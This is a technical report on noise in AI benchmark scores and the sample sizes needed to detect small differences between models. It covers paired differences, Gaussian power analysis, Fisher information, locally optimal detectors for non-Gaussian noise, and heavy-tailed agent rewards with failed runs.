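# Non-Gaussian noise in AI benchmark scores and the power to detect small changes

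## How a benchmark comparison is planned and what noise means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that developers and researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each answer gets a score, which is often 1 if right and 0 if wrong but may also be a fraction, a grade from 1 to 5 or a probability. The benchmark result is usually the average score over all the questions, expressed as a percentage. Benchmarks vary widely in size. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions, while HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, has 164.

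Many decisions depend on small differences between such results. A developer who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run needs to know whether it lost a point of accuracy, and a safety team may need to know whether a new version refuses dangerous requests two points less often than the old one. A measured gap of that size can be a real difference between the models, or it can be noise, which is variation in measured scores that does not come from a real difference. Before running the comparison, an evaluator can calculate how many questions are needed to tell the two apart. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted long-established statistics into a method for doing this with language models, and most later work on the subject builds on that method or criticizes it.

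### Prediction noise and data noise

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Prediction noise is the part of the noise that comes from this randomness. Evaluators can reduce it by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at temperature zero, for instance because providers process requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

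Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Miller imagines that the benchmark's makers sampled them from an endless supply of possible questions. The evaluator wants the model's average over the whole supply, but any one sample may happen to suit the model or not. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which gave the two kinds of noise these names, has a simple example. On 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, and so have no prediction noise, a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move either result by about 5 points, so B's 2-point lead is too small to show that B is better.

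In Miller's notation the score on question i is

s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is the model's average score on that question over endless repetitions and ε_i is a random remainder that averages zero. The variance of a score (its average squared distance from the mean) then splits into two parts:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[Var(ε_i)].

Var(x) is the data noise, and the last term, the average variance of the remainder, is the prediction noise. Asking every question K times and averaging the answers divides the prediction noise by K but leaves the data noise unchanged. Miller works this out for right-or-wrong questions whose chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a data variance of 1/12 and a prediction variance of 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

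Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise, although doing so may take less compute. Suppose the model's chances of answering each question correctly on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is still 1/4.

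Data noise matters when a conclusion extends beyond the questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone checking only whether a model still behaves as it did last week on the same prompts can ignore data noise, but someone claiming that one model is better at science than another has to account for it.

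### Paired differences

Two models usually face the same questions, and the evaluator can take advantage of this by subtracting their scores question by question. The result for question i is the paired difference

d_i = s_A,i − s_B,i.

A question that is hard for both models lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. The variance of the difference d is Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B), where the covariance is larger when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

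If two models' question scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), the company's summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks, which gives a factor of 1.4 to 3.3 (own calculation). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared paired and unpaired planning on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, and the unpaired plan needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions. That paper credits Miller with only the unpaired formula, although Miller's own planning formula is paired.

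From here on, σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences (the square root of their variance). The average of n independent differences has a standard error of σ/√n, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the average over an unlimited supply of questions. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many questions.

### The Gaussian plan

The usual test is to divide the average difference by its standard error and conclude that the models differ if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the two models are equally good and the average difference follows a Gaussian (the bell-shaped normal distribution), the result falls outside this range 5% of the time, which is the false-positive rate. The test is two-sided because either model might be better.

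Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose that the true difference is δ. The measured average then scatters around δ, and the test detects the difference whenever the average comes out above 1.96 standard errors. Now, 80% of a Gaussian lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, then, δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

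δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ/√n.

Solving for n gives the standard plan:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 σ²/δ².

(The rounded figures give 7.84; more decimals give 7.85.) Solving the formula for the difference gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference the test detects with the chosen power.

If the paired differences on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, an evaluator who wants to detect a change of 1 point needs 7.85 × 100/1, or about 785 questions (own calculation, as are the other figures in this paragraph). The standard error is then 0.36 points, and the evaluator will declare a change if the measured difference exceeds 0.70 points. Detecting a half-point change requires 3,140 questions. With only 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect is 2 points.

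The 0.84 is needed because a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors falls right on the threshold, so half of all experiments would miss it. Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison on HumanEval, between models near 50% accuracy, needs a measured gap of about 11 points to reach significance. An 80% chance of measuring a gap that large requires a true gap of 15 or 16 points (own calculation). Wang also shows that using paired differences and many answers per question reduces the gap needed for significance to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models.

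Miller's version of the formula keeps the two kinds of noise apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

Here ω² is the data variance of the paired differences, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Miller's worked example assumes that ω² is 1/9, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and that there is no prediction noise. Detecting a difference of 3 points then requires 969 questions, hence the advice that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000.

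Miller's example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between two models' scores. If each model's scores have variance 1/12 and the two correlate at 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and the comparison needs 727 questions (own calculation). Miller also uses 1/9 in a second example, in which 198 questions have a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating systems that write software, repeats both numbers. With the corrected variance, they would be about 12.9 and 6.8 (own calculation). The error does not affect the formula or the case for repeated answers.

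### Why the plan works for scores that are not Gaussian

Single paired differences seldom look Gaussian. On right-or-wrong questions, they can only be −1, 0 or 1. The plan only needs their average to be roughly Gaussian, which the central limit theorem guarantees when there are enough questions. The average can land far from its centre only if most of the differences deviate in the same direction, and there are far fewer ways for that to happen than for high and low values to cancel. As the number of questions grows, the distribution of the average comes to depend only on the mean and variance of the single differences. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, state this formally: for n independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ², the distribution of √n times (average − μ) approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² as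 n grows.

The theorem requires finite variance, which any score confined between 0 and 100 has. Scores without an upper limit, such as the time or money a task consumes, may not have it, and a few enormous values can dominate any estimate of their variance. The theorem also requires the observations to be nearly independent. Ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages, and an evaluator who ignores this will underestimate the standard error. The usual remedy is to use clustered standard errors.

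The Gaussian approximation also requires enough data, and how much is enough depends on the scores. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the approximation's error by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of questions, but is larger for scores that are lopsided or heavy-tailed (with extreme values much more often than in a Gaussian of the same spread). Wang's rule of thumb is more than 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues prefer several hundred. They simulated right-or-wrong benchmarks with known true accuracies and computed the usual 95% confidence intervals, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On very small benchmarks the method can fail completely, giving an interval of zero width to a model that answers every question correctly.

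A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points in coverage at n = 100 is a minor concern for a plan that already calls for hundreds of questions. The danger is greater when the formula itself prescribes a small sample. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) used a similar Gaussian formula to plan audits of whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. The formula prescribed small sample sizes, which proved miscalibrated in all nine settings that had passed the paper's validity checks. The paper replaced the formula with a simulation of the actual test, and the simulation erred on the safe side.

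### The recipe in use

Besides power analysis, Miller recommends that evaluators report a standard error with every result, average several answers per question (or use the model's probability for the right answer, where the format allows it), and test paired differences instead of comparing two averages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now gives similar official advice, telling evaluators to choose the number of questions by power analysis where possible, run several trials per question and report uncertainty. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) proposes that anyone testing a compressed model should publish the minimum detectable effect beforehand. This effect is about 4 points for a test of 500 right-or-wrong questions, assuming the original and compressed models disagree on 10% of them. In the paper's pilot, 15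 of the 16 accuracy changes were under 2 points.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library of the same name for these calculations. It takes a table of scores by question and returns either a difference with its confidence interval and a significance test, or the number of questions needed for a chosen power. The power function uses a Gaussian approximation for two separate proportions, so by default it does not account for the reduction in questions needed that comes from pairing. Including a correlation requires simulation. As a demonstration, the paper reanalyses published MMLU results for nine models. Only the overall accuracies were public, so the tests were unpaired, and they were corrected for the 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. This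 roughly matches the formula, by which an unpaired comparison near 90% accuracy needs some 14,100 questions to detect a difference of one point (own calculation). MMLU has about that many.

### What the formula leaves out

The plan uses only one property of the noise, its variance, and evaluators do not always estimate it correctly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. A plan based on standard errors that were too small by the same amount would need roughly three to six times as many questions as it prescribes (own calculation).

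Even when the variance is right, the average can be a slow way to detect a change. Suppose two models' scores differ by less than a tenth of a point on 99 questions in every 100, and by 100 points on the remaining one, as often in one direction as in the other. The standard deviation of the paired differences is 10 points, as in the earlier example, so the plan again requires 785 questions to detect a change of one point. If one model then improves by exactly one point on every question, someone reading the list of differences will notice within a dozen rows, because nearly every entry has moved from about 0 to about 1. The average is slower to show this only because the rare 100-point differences swamp it. But if the model had gained the same one-point average by winning all of those rare questions instead of half, the differences on the other 99 in each 100 would be unchanged, and a method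 that disregarded extreme values would miss the improvement entirely.

For a given variance, the shape of the noise affects how much less data an evaluator could need by using a better summary of the scores than the average. The possible reduction depends on a property of the noise distribution called Fisher information. Whether the evaluator can achieve this reduction depends on how the change being tested affects the scores.

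## How Fisher information limits the detection of a small shift

Much of the theory of detecting small changes comes from engineers who wanted to find weak radio signals in static. Atmospheric static often arrives in bursts, which makes it heavy-tailed, and detectors designed for Gaussian noise work poorly in it. The engineers' problem has the same form as comparing two AI models question by question. An engineer has n readings and needs to know whether they contain only noise or also a weak constant signal. An evaluator has n paired differences and needs to know whether they contain only noise or also a small real difference δ. In both cases

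x_i = δ + z_i,

where x_i is the i-th observation and z_i is its noise. Assume for now that the noise values are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0, variance σ² and density f. (The density f(x) is the height of the distribution's curve at x, so it is large where values are common.) Adding the same δ to every observation is a location shift. It slides the curve sideways and leaves its shape unchanged.

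### The locally optimal detector

Suppose the evaluator knows f and wants to distinguish δ = 0 from one particular positive δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of testing, the most powerful test at any chosen false-positive rate uses the likelihood ratio. This is the probability density of the data with the shift divided by their density without it, and the test declares a shift when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Because the observations are independent, the ratio is a product with one factor per observation, and its logarithm is a sum:

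log LR = Σ log[f(x_i − δ)/f(x_i)].

To use this test, an evaluator has to specify δ, which is unknown. The threshold is also hard to set, because the distribution of the sum is usually difficult to calculate when the noise isn't Gaussian (Alexandrou, 1978, *On Optimum Data Quantization for Signal Detection*).

Both problems ease when δ is small. A curve looks nearly straight over a short distance, so

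log f(x − δ) ≈ log f(x) − δ f′(x)/f(x),

where f′ is the slope of f. Putting this into the sum gives

log LR ≈ δ Σ g_opt(x_i), with g_opt(x) = −f′(x)/f(x).

The unknown δ is now only a factor in front of the sum. It no longer affects which data sets give a high value and which a low one, so a single test serves for every small positive shift. The function g_opt is the optimal nonlinearity, and the test that adds up g_opt(x_i) and compares the total with a threshold is the locally optimal detector. (Statisticians call g_opt the score function, but it has nothing to do with benchmark scores.)

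Where the density falls steeply to the right, shifting the curve to the right makes observations much more common. An observation there is therefore good evidence of an upward shift, and g_opt is large and positive. Where the density is flat, g_opt is zero because a small shift doesn't change the density there.

Engineers disagreed at first about the best way to detect weak signals. Alexandrou recounts that Middleton used a series expansion like the one above to derive an essentially linear receiver, which weights the raw readings and adds them up. Rudnick showed that the best receiver had to be nonlinear, and Algazi and Lerner settled the disagreement in his favour by showing that Middleton had left necessary terms out of the expansion.

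Capon (1961), in *On the asymptotic efficiency of locally optimum detectors*, argued on practical grounds that a detector should be designed only for weak signals, since even a mediocre detector finds strong ones easily. Capon also showed that, in the limit of weak signals and many observations, the locally optimal detector needs no more data than the Neyman–Pearson test. Miller and Thomas (1972), in *Detectors for Discrete-Time Signals in Non-Gaussian Noise*, define the same detector as the test, among all those with a given false-positive rate, whose power rises most steeply as δ moves away from zero.

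The signal can vary across questions. If an evaluator expects a change to be twice as large on some questions as on others, the detector multiplies each g_opt(x_i) by the expected relative size of the change on that question before summing. *Detection of weak signals in non-Gaussian noise* (Lu and Eisenstein, 1981) describes the general design, which passes each reading through the nonlinearity and then applies the filter that would be best for that signal in Gaussian noise.

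### No sum of the observations can do better

To see how much the optimal nonlinearity gains, we compare tests that apply a function g to each observation and add up the results. The average uses g(x) = x, and a test that only counts positive and negative differences uses g(x) = 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. If g doesn't average zero when there is no shift, we subtract a constant so that it does.

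With a small shift δ, the average value of g(x) becomes

∫ g(x) f(x − δ) dx ≈ −δ ∫ g(x) f′(x) dx = δ E[g(x) g_opt(x)],

where E denotes the average over the noise. The last step only rewrites −f′ as g_opt times f. The variance of g(x) stays close to E[g²], because the shift is small. Over n observations, then, the shift raises the sum by nδE[g g_opt], while the standard deviation of the sum is √(nE[g²]). Dividing the first by the second gives the distance, in standard deviations, by which the shift moves the sum:

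δ√(nξ), where ξ = E[g g_opt]²/E[g²].

The quantity ξ is the efficacy of the test. It measures how much each observation contributes to detection.

By the central limit theorem the sum is roughly Gaussian when n is large. Let Q(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u, and let Q⁻¹ be the inverse function, so that Q⁻¹(0.025) = 1.96. A one-sided test with false-positive rate α puts its threshold Q⁻¹(α) standard deviations above zero, and its power is

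Q(Q⁻¹(α) − δ√(nξ)).

Power therefore depends on the choice of g only through ξ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits ξ. The inequality states that E[ab]² is never greater than E[a²]E[b²], and that the two are equal only when a is a constant multiple of b. With a = g and b = g_opt,

ξ ≤ E[g_opt²] = ∫ f′(x)²/f(x) dx = I.

This upper limit, I, is the Fisher information of the noise for a location shift. A shift of δ changes the log-probability of an observation by about δ g_opt(x), so I measures how sharply the probability of the data responds when δ moves slightly away from zero. Only g_opt and its multiples reach the limit. The greatest power that any test of this kind can have against a small shift is therefore

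Q(Q⁻¹(α) − δ√(nI)).

The derivation follows *Fisher information as a metric of locally optimal processing and stochastic resonance* (Duan, Chapeau-Blondeau and Abbott, 2012), which shows that Fisher information also sets the limit for several other tasks, including estimation. No unbiased estimate of δ from n observations can have a standard error below 1/√(nI), at least when δ is the only unknown. An evaluator who reports confidence intervals instead of running tests therefore faces the same limit.

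### Why the shift shrinks as the sample grows

The Cauchy–Schwarz argument covers only tests that sum a function of each observation. An evaluator might instead use the median, the ranks of the observations, or a procedure with no simple formula. Showing that no test of any kind does better requires a different argument, which starts from an odd feature of how statisticians compare tests.

The obvious way to compare two tests is to fix a shift and see what happens as n grows. This fails because every reasonable test reaches a power of 1 in the end, as Duchi (2021), in *Asymptotic testing*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, explains. The statistician's remedy is to make the problem harder at the same rate as the data accumulate, by setting

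δ = h/√n

with h fixed. The power then settles at some value between α and 1, and that value differs from test to test. Nobody supposes that the gap between two real models narrows as an evaluator adds questions. The device is a way of approximating the situation in which evaluators actually find themselves, with a sample just large enough to make a small shift detectable. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation is 10 points, the plans for detecting 1 point (785 questions) and half a point (3,140) both have h = 28 (own calculation), so for the purposes of the theory they are the same problem.

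With δ = h/√n, the expansion of the log-likelihood ratio needs one more term:

log LR ≈ hΔ − h²I/2, where Δ = (1/√n) Σ g_opt(x_i).

The second term comes from the curvature of log f. Over many observations the curvature averages to −I, so this term is a constant and only Δ carries information about whether there is a shift. Without a shift, Δ is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and variance I. Statisticians call this property local asymptotic normality.

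The same expression for the log-likelihood ratio arises in a simpler problem: deciding from a single reading whether a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/I has mean 0 or h. *Local asymptotic Normality* (Kasy, 2026) gives this as the reason for studying the Gaussian case, since any sufficiently smooth model turns into it in the limit. The best test is to declare a shift if the reading is high enough, and its power is Q(Q⁻¹(α) − h√I). Since h = δ√n, this is the power already found for the locally optimal detector. *Local Asymptotics and Optimality* (Duchi, 2021) states as a theorem that, in the limit, no test with false-positive rate α has greater power.

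### Why Gaussian noise is the hardest case

Fisher information depends on the units. If an evaluator measures scores in percentage points instead of fractions, every noise value becomes 100 times larger and I falls by a factor of 10,000. Multiplying by the variance removes the dependence. The standardised Fisher information

J = σ²I

depends only on the shape of the noise.

J is never less than 1. The proof needs only the inequality above, applied to the average. For g(x) = x,

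E[x g_opt(x)] = −∫ x f′(x) dx = ∫ f(x) dx = 1,

where the middle step is integration by parts and requires x f(x) to vanish at both ends. The efficacy of the average is therefore 1/σ². No efficacy exceeds I, so 1/σ² ≤ I, which is the same as J ≥ 1.

The two sides are equal only if g_opt is a multiple of x. In that case −f′(x)/f(x) = cx for some constant c, so log f(x) is a constant minus cx²/2, which makes f Gaussian. Every other smooth shape with finite variance has J above 1. *Fisher information as a performance metric for locally optimum processing* (Duan, Chapeau-Blondeau and Abbott, 2011) gives this proof for symmetric noise, but it also works for asymmetric noise. *Optimum Fisherian Information for Multivariate Distributions* (Basar, 1977) extended the result to observations that consist of several numbers.

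The consequence for planning follows from the power formula. With the Gaussian plan's error rate and power, δ√(nI) has to equal 1.96 + 0.84. Replacing I with J/σ² and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 σ²/(Jδ²).

This is the Gaussian plan divided by J. Asymptotic relative efficiency, which Capon took from the statistician Pitman, is the ratio of the sample sizes that two tests need for the same power, in the limit of small shifts and large samples. Miller and Thomas showed that the greatest efficiency any such detector can have relative to the average is σ²∫f′²/f dx, which is J.

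The table gives J for some common noise shapes, with the number of questions needed to detect a one-point shift when the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column is for the sign test, which uses only the sign of each difference. Its efficiency relative to the average is 4σ²f(0)². The question counts were calculated for this report from the large-sample formulas and rounded up.

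| Noise shape | J | Questions, best test | Questions, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 785 | 1,233 |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 716 | 955 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.25 | 628 | 818 |
| Laplace | 2 | 393 | 393 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2 | 393 | 485 |

The logistic distribution looks much like a Gaussian with slightly heavier tails. The Laplace distribution has a sharp central peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. Student t distributions are bell-shaped, with tails that get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, gets smaller. For t distributions, a formula in Miller and Thomas simplifies to J = ν(ν + 1)/((ν − 2)(ν + 3)) (own calculation). J is about 1.06 for ν = 10 and grows without limit as ν approaches 2, where the variance becomes infinite.

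So an evaluator gains very little by exploiting mild departures from the Gaussian. If the differences follow a logistic distribution, the evaluator could save at most 9% of the questions, which would seldom justify switching to an unfamiliar test.

Noise with lighter tails than a Gaussian also has J above 1. Miller and Thomas consider densities proportional to exp(−|x/a|^c), where a sets the spread. These include the Laplace at c = 1 and the Gaussian at c = 2. At c = 4, where extreme values are much rarer than in a Gaussian, J is 1.37 (calculated here from their formula).

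### What the optimal nonlinearity does to the data

For Gaussian noise, g_opt(x) = x/σ². This function is a straight line, so summing it over the data is equivalent to averaging the data, and the usual test is already the best one.

For Laplace noise, log f falls at the same rate at every distance from the centre. The optimal nonlinearity is therefore a constant for positive x and minus the same constant for negative x, which makes the sign test the locally optimal detector. This test ignores the sizes of the differences, so a difference of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 50. With Laplace noise, the sizes contain no further evidence about a small shift.

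For Student t noise with scale s, the function is

g_opt(x) = (ν + 1)x/(νs² + x²).

The weight given to a difference x rises nearly in a straight line for small x, reaches a peak and then falls back towards zero. With ν = 3 and a standard deviation of 10 points, the peak is at 10 points, and a difference of 100 points gets the same weight as a difference of 1 point (own calculation). With such heavy tails, a 100-point difference is almost certainly due to noise, and a one-point shift would hardly change its probability. Miller and Thomas found that the optimal nonlinearity returns to zero in this way for every distribution in a broad family whose tails fall off as a power of x.

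The logistic distribution is an intermediate case. Its optimal nonlinearity is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off for large values, so the detector caps the influence of extreme differences without reducing it further. Light-tailed noise has the opposite effect. At c = 4 in the family above, g_opt is proportional to x³, so the best detector gives the largest differences far more weight than the average does.

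The table shows how much efficiency a test loses by using the wrong function. The sign test is the best possible for Laplace noise but needs 57% more questions than the average when the noise is Gaussian. Even when the noise follows a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the sign test does slightly worse than the average.

### Uniform noise

The theory does not cover some noise shapes because their density jumps, and f′ does not exist at a jump. With uniform noise, for example, every value between −a and a is equally likely and no other value occurs. The data contain a great deal of information about a shift, all of it at the edges, where the density jumps. A single observation above a proves that the distribution has moved up. Applying the formula mechanically would still give zero information, because the density is flat between the edges and g_opt is therefore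 zero there.

The best strategy is to look for such an observation. After an upward shift of δ, each observation exceeds a with probability δ/(2a), so the chance that at least one of n does so is about 1 − exp(−nδ/(2a)). Because this chance depends on nδ rather than δ√n, the detectable shift shrinks as 1/n. With a standard deviation of 10 points, an evaluator would need 55 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift and 111 for a half-point shift, and would never raise a false alarm (own calculation). The Gaussian plan requires 785 and 3,140 questions.

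A general rule in Duchi's slides on optimality explains the difference between the two rates. Two distributions are just distinguishable with n observations when the squared Hellinger distance between them is of order 1/n. For a smooth density and a copy shifted by δ, this distance is about δ²I/8, so the smallest detectable shift is of order 1/√n. For a uniform density of width 2a, the distance is δ/(2a), so the smallest detectable shift is of order 1/n (own calculation). The 2011 paper by Duan and colleagues accordingly counts uniform noise among the shapes with infinite Fisher information.

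Such gains require an evaluator to know exactly where the edges are, and the edges must move with the shift. Benchmark scores have hard limits at 0 and 100, but these limits stay fixed when a model improves, so an evaluator can't detect an improvement by seeing a score above 100.

### Two claims about the Gaussian plan

When benchmark noise is not Gaussian, a plan that assumes Gaussian noise may still be right, depending on which test the evaluator will run.

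The usual test of the average difference is a t-test. In large samples, its power depends on the noise only through σ, as Duchi's slides on asymptotic testing show, so the Gaussian plan is correct for this test whether the differences are Gaussian, Laplace or Student t with 3 degrees of freedom.

The plan is pessimistic only about what the best test could do, and the saving is available only to someone who runs that test. Suppose an evaluator learns that the noise is Laplace, divides the plan by 2 and then runs a t-test on 393 questions out of habit. The power is 51%, and about half of all real one-point changes will go unnoticed. Keeping the 785 questions and switching to the sign test would instead raise the power from 80% to 96%. (Both figures are own calculations, the second from the exact probabilities of the signs.)

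### What has to hold

The first condition is that the change is a pure location shift, where every observation moves by the same amount, or at least in a pattern known beforehand. Real improvements often don't meet this condition. Answers marked 0 or 1 cannot all rise by a hundredth, and a model may gain its extra point on only a few questions. The average and a nonlinear detector then measure different things, so a method that disregarded extreme values could miss the improvement in the earlier example.

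The evaluator also has to know or learn the shape of the noise. Miller and Thomas found that the best nonlinearity "depends in surprisingly critical ways on the exact noise density", and they noted that few people had studied how much a small error in the assumed density would weaken detection. But Lu and Eisenstein later reported, in *Suboptimum detection of weak signals in non-Gaussian noise* (1983), that a simpler detector performs well across a wide range of noise shapes, and they sketched an adaptive version for noise of unknown shape. An evaluator with enough data can similarly estimate the shape from the scores, or use a rank-based test, which does not require a density.

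The likelihood ratio is a product of separate terms only if the observations are independent. Miller and Thomas warned that neighbouring readings from a radio receiver with limited bandwidth are dependent, and that the best detector might then look quite different. Benchmark questions that share a passage have the same problem. Correlation may reduce the effective amount of data by a different proportion for the average than for the optimal detector, so J may no longer give the right ratio between the two.

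Engineers have checked the last condition, a small shift and a large sample, in detail. Dadi and Marks (1987), in *Detector Relative Efficiencies in the Presence of Laplace Noise*, used exact formulas for the best detector in Laplace noise, which are available for hardly any other non-Gaussian shape. They found that the ratio of the sample size the average needs to the one the best detector needs approaches 2 fairly quickly when the test may err 10% of the time in each direction, but slowly when the permitted error rate is 1 in 100,000. When they held the shift fixed instead of letting it shrink, the best detector's advantage over the average fell to a factor of about 1.58 for shifts near 1.4 standard deviations (own conversion of units) and rose again to 8/3 for very large shifts. *A Relative Efficiency study of Some Popular Detectors* (1982) also concludes that the asymptotic ratio can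 be a poor guide even for some very large samples.

The large-sample formula has only a modest error for the shifts that evaluators care about. With Laplace noise and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, as in the running example, it gives 393 questions. The formulas in Dadi and Marks give about 410 for the best test, and an exact treatment of the signs gives about 450 for the sign test (own calculations). The sign test needs more questions than the large-sample formula predicts because that formula treats the density as flat between 0 and δ, while the Laplace density starts falling immediately from its peak.

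The approximation can also fail completely. In the earlier example, two models' scores nearly agreed on 99 questions in 100 and differed by 100 points on the rest. If the differences scatter around 0, 100 and −100 with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, J is about 40,000, and dividing the Gaussian plan's sample size by J gives a fiftieth of a question (own calculation). This result is meaningless because the theory assumes a small shift, and a one-point shift is 20 times the standard deviation. A very large J is a sign that the evaluator should calculate or simulate the power of the actual test.

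## Continuous scores with heavy tails

Some benchmarks measure a quantity, such as how much faster a program runs, what a task costs, or how closely predictions match the truth, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Such scores can have heavy tails, which in theory allow the largest reductions in sample size. In the running example (σ = 10 points, a true shift of 1 point), the t-test needs 785 pairs, while the best test needs about 628 under Student t noise with 5 degrees of freedom and about 393 with 3. Whether an evaluator can achieve this reduction depends on where the extreme values come from. In current tests of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own), many extreme values come from runs that fail outright.

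### Rewards that drop to zero

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave coding agents eight hours per task to speed up 32 scientific programs. The reward for a task is

r = C × max(0, 1 − T/B),

where B is the original running time, T is the new one, and C is 1 if the program's output passes the correctness checks and 0 if it does not. A correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5, or 50 points out of 100. A program that runs ten times as fast but gives a wrong answer earns nothing.

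Eight agents attempted every task three times. Depending on the agent, the overall score (the average of the 32 rewards) had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, while the reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. Averaging over the tasks explains most of this difference. If the tasks vary independently, dividing by √32 reduces 6.9 and 13.2 points to 1.2 and 2.3 (own calculation), so the overall score can be fairly steady even when the rewards on individual tasks are very noisy.

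Part of this noise comes from the scoring, not the agents. Liu and colleagues judged each of 173 finished programs twice more. The measured speed-up typically varied by about 3%, but ten programs passed the correctness checks once and failed once. For a program that halves the running time, a 3% timing error moves the reward by about 1.5 points, and a failed check lowers it by 50 (own calculation). Scores therefore cluster narrowly, with an occasional drop to zero.

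Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found failures to be far more common. Their agents had to find a published scientific model, work out how to run it and use it to solve one of four tasks. For each task, the researchers tested 432 configurations, varying settings such as the time limit and the information in the prompt, and ran each one five times. In 42% of configurations (18% to 72%, depending on the task), the agent finished some runs but not others. Even among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

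One of the tasks, estimating the redshift of galaxies, is scored by R², which cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Seven of the 1,647 completed runs scored below about −7.5, and Wiedmann and colleagues excluded them as extreme outliers. Even if all seven had scored exactly at the cut-off, they would have added about 0.23 to the variance of the scores, compared with a run-to-run variance of about 0.4 for a typical configuration without them (own calculation). Excluding them makes the other runs easier to compare, but it also hides a possible difference between the models, because six of the seven came from the smallest of the three.

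Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, met this problem earlier. A learning algorithm may succeed with one random seed and fail with another, so the distribution of its results has two peaks. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated comparisons with Gaussian, skewed and two-peaked results and measured each test's false-positive rate and power. They recommended Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. Their advice covers which familiar test is safest with a handful of runs, but not how much power a test designed for the noise could add.

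### Two ways to gain a point

A version of the running example with failures shows what such a test would and would not detect. Suppose that in 97 pairs out of 100 the difference between two models follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 points. In the other 3 pairs one of the models fails, and the difference is about 50 points in one direction or the other. The overall standard deviation is again 10 points, and the t-test needs about 780 pairs to detect a one-point change. (All figures for this example are own calculations from large-sample formulas.)

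If one model improves by a point on every task it completes, an evaluator can detect the improvement with far fewer pairs. Discarding all differences larger than 25 points leaves only the Gaussian part, so the test needs about 200 pairs, which is the reduction the theory predicts.

But a model can also gain a point on average by failing less often. If it wins 2.5% of the pairs because the other model fails and loses 0.5% because it fails itself, its average lead is 1 point, and the test that discards large differences can't detect it at any sample size. The t-test still needs about 780 pairs, but it measures the average difference however the improvement came about.

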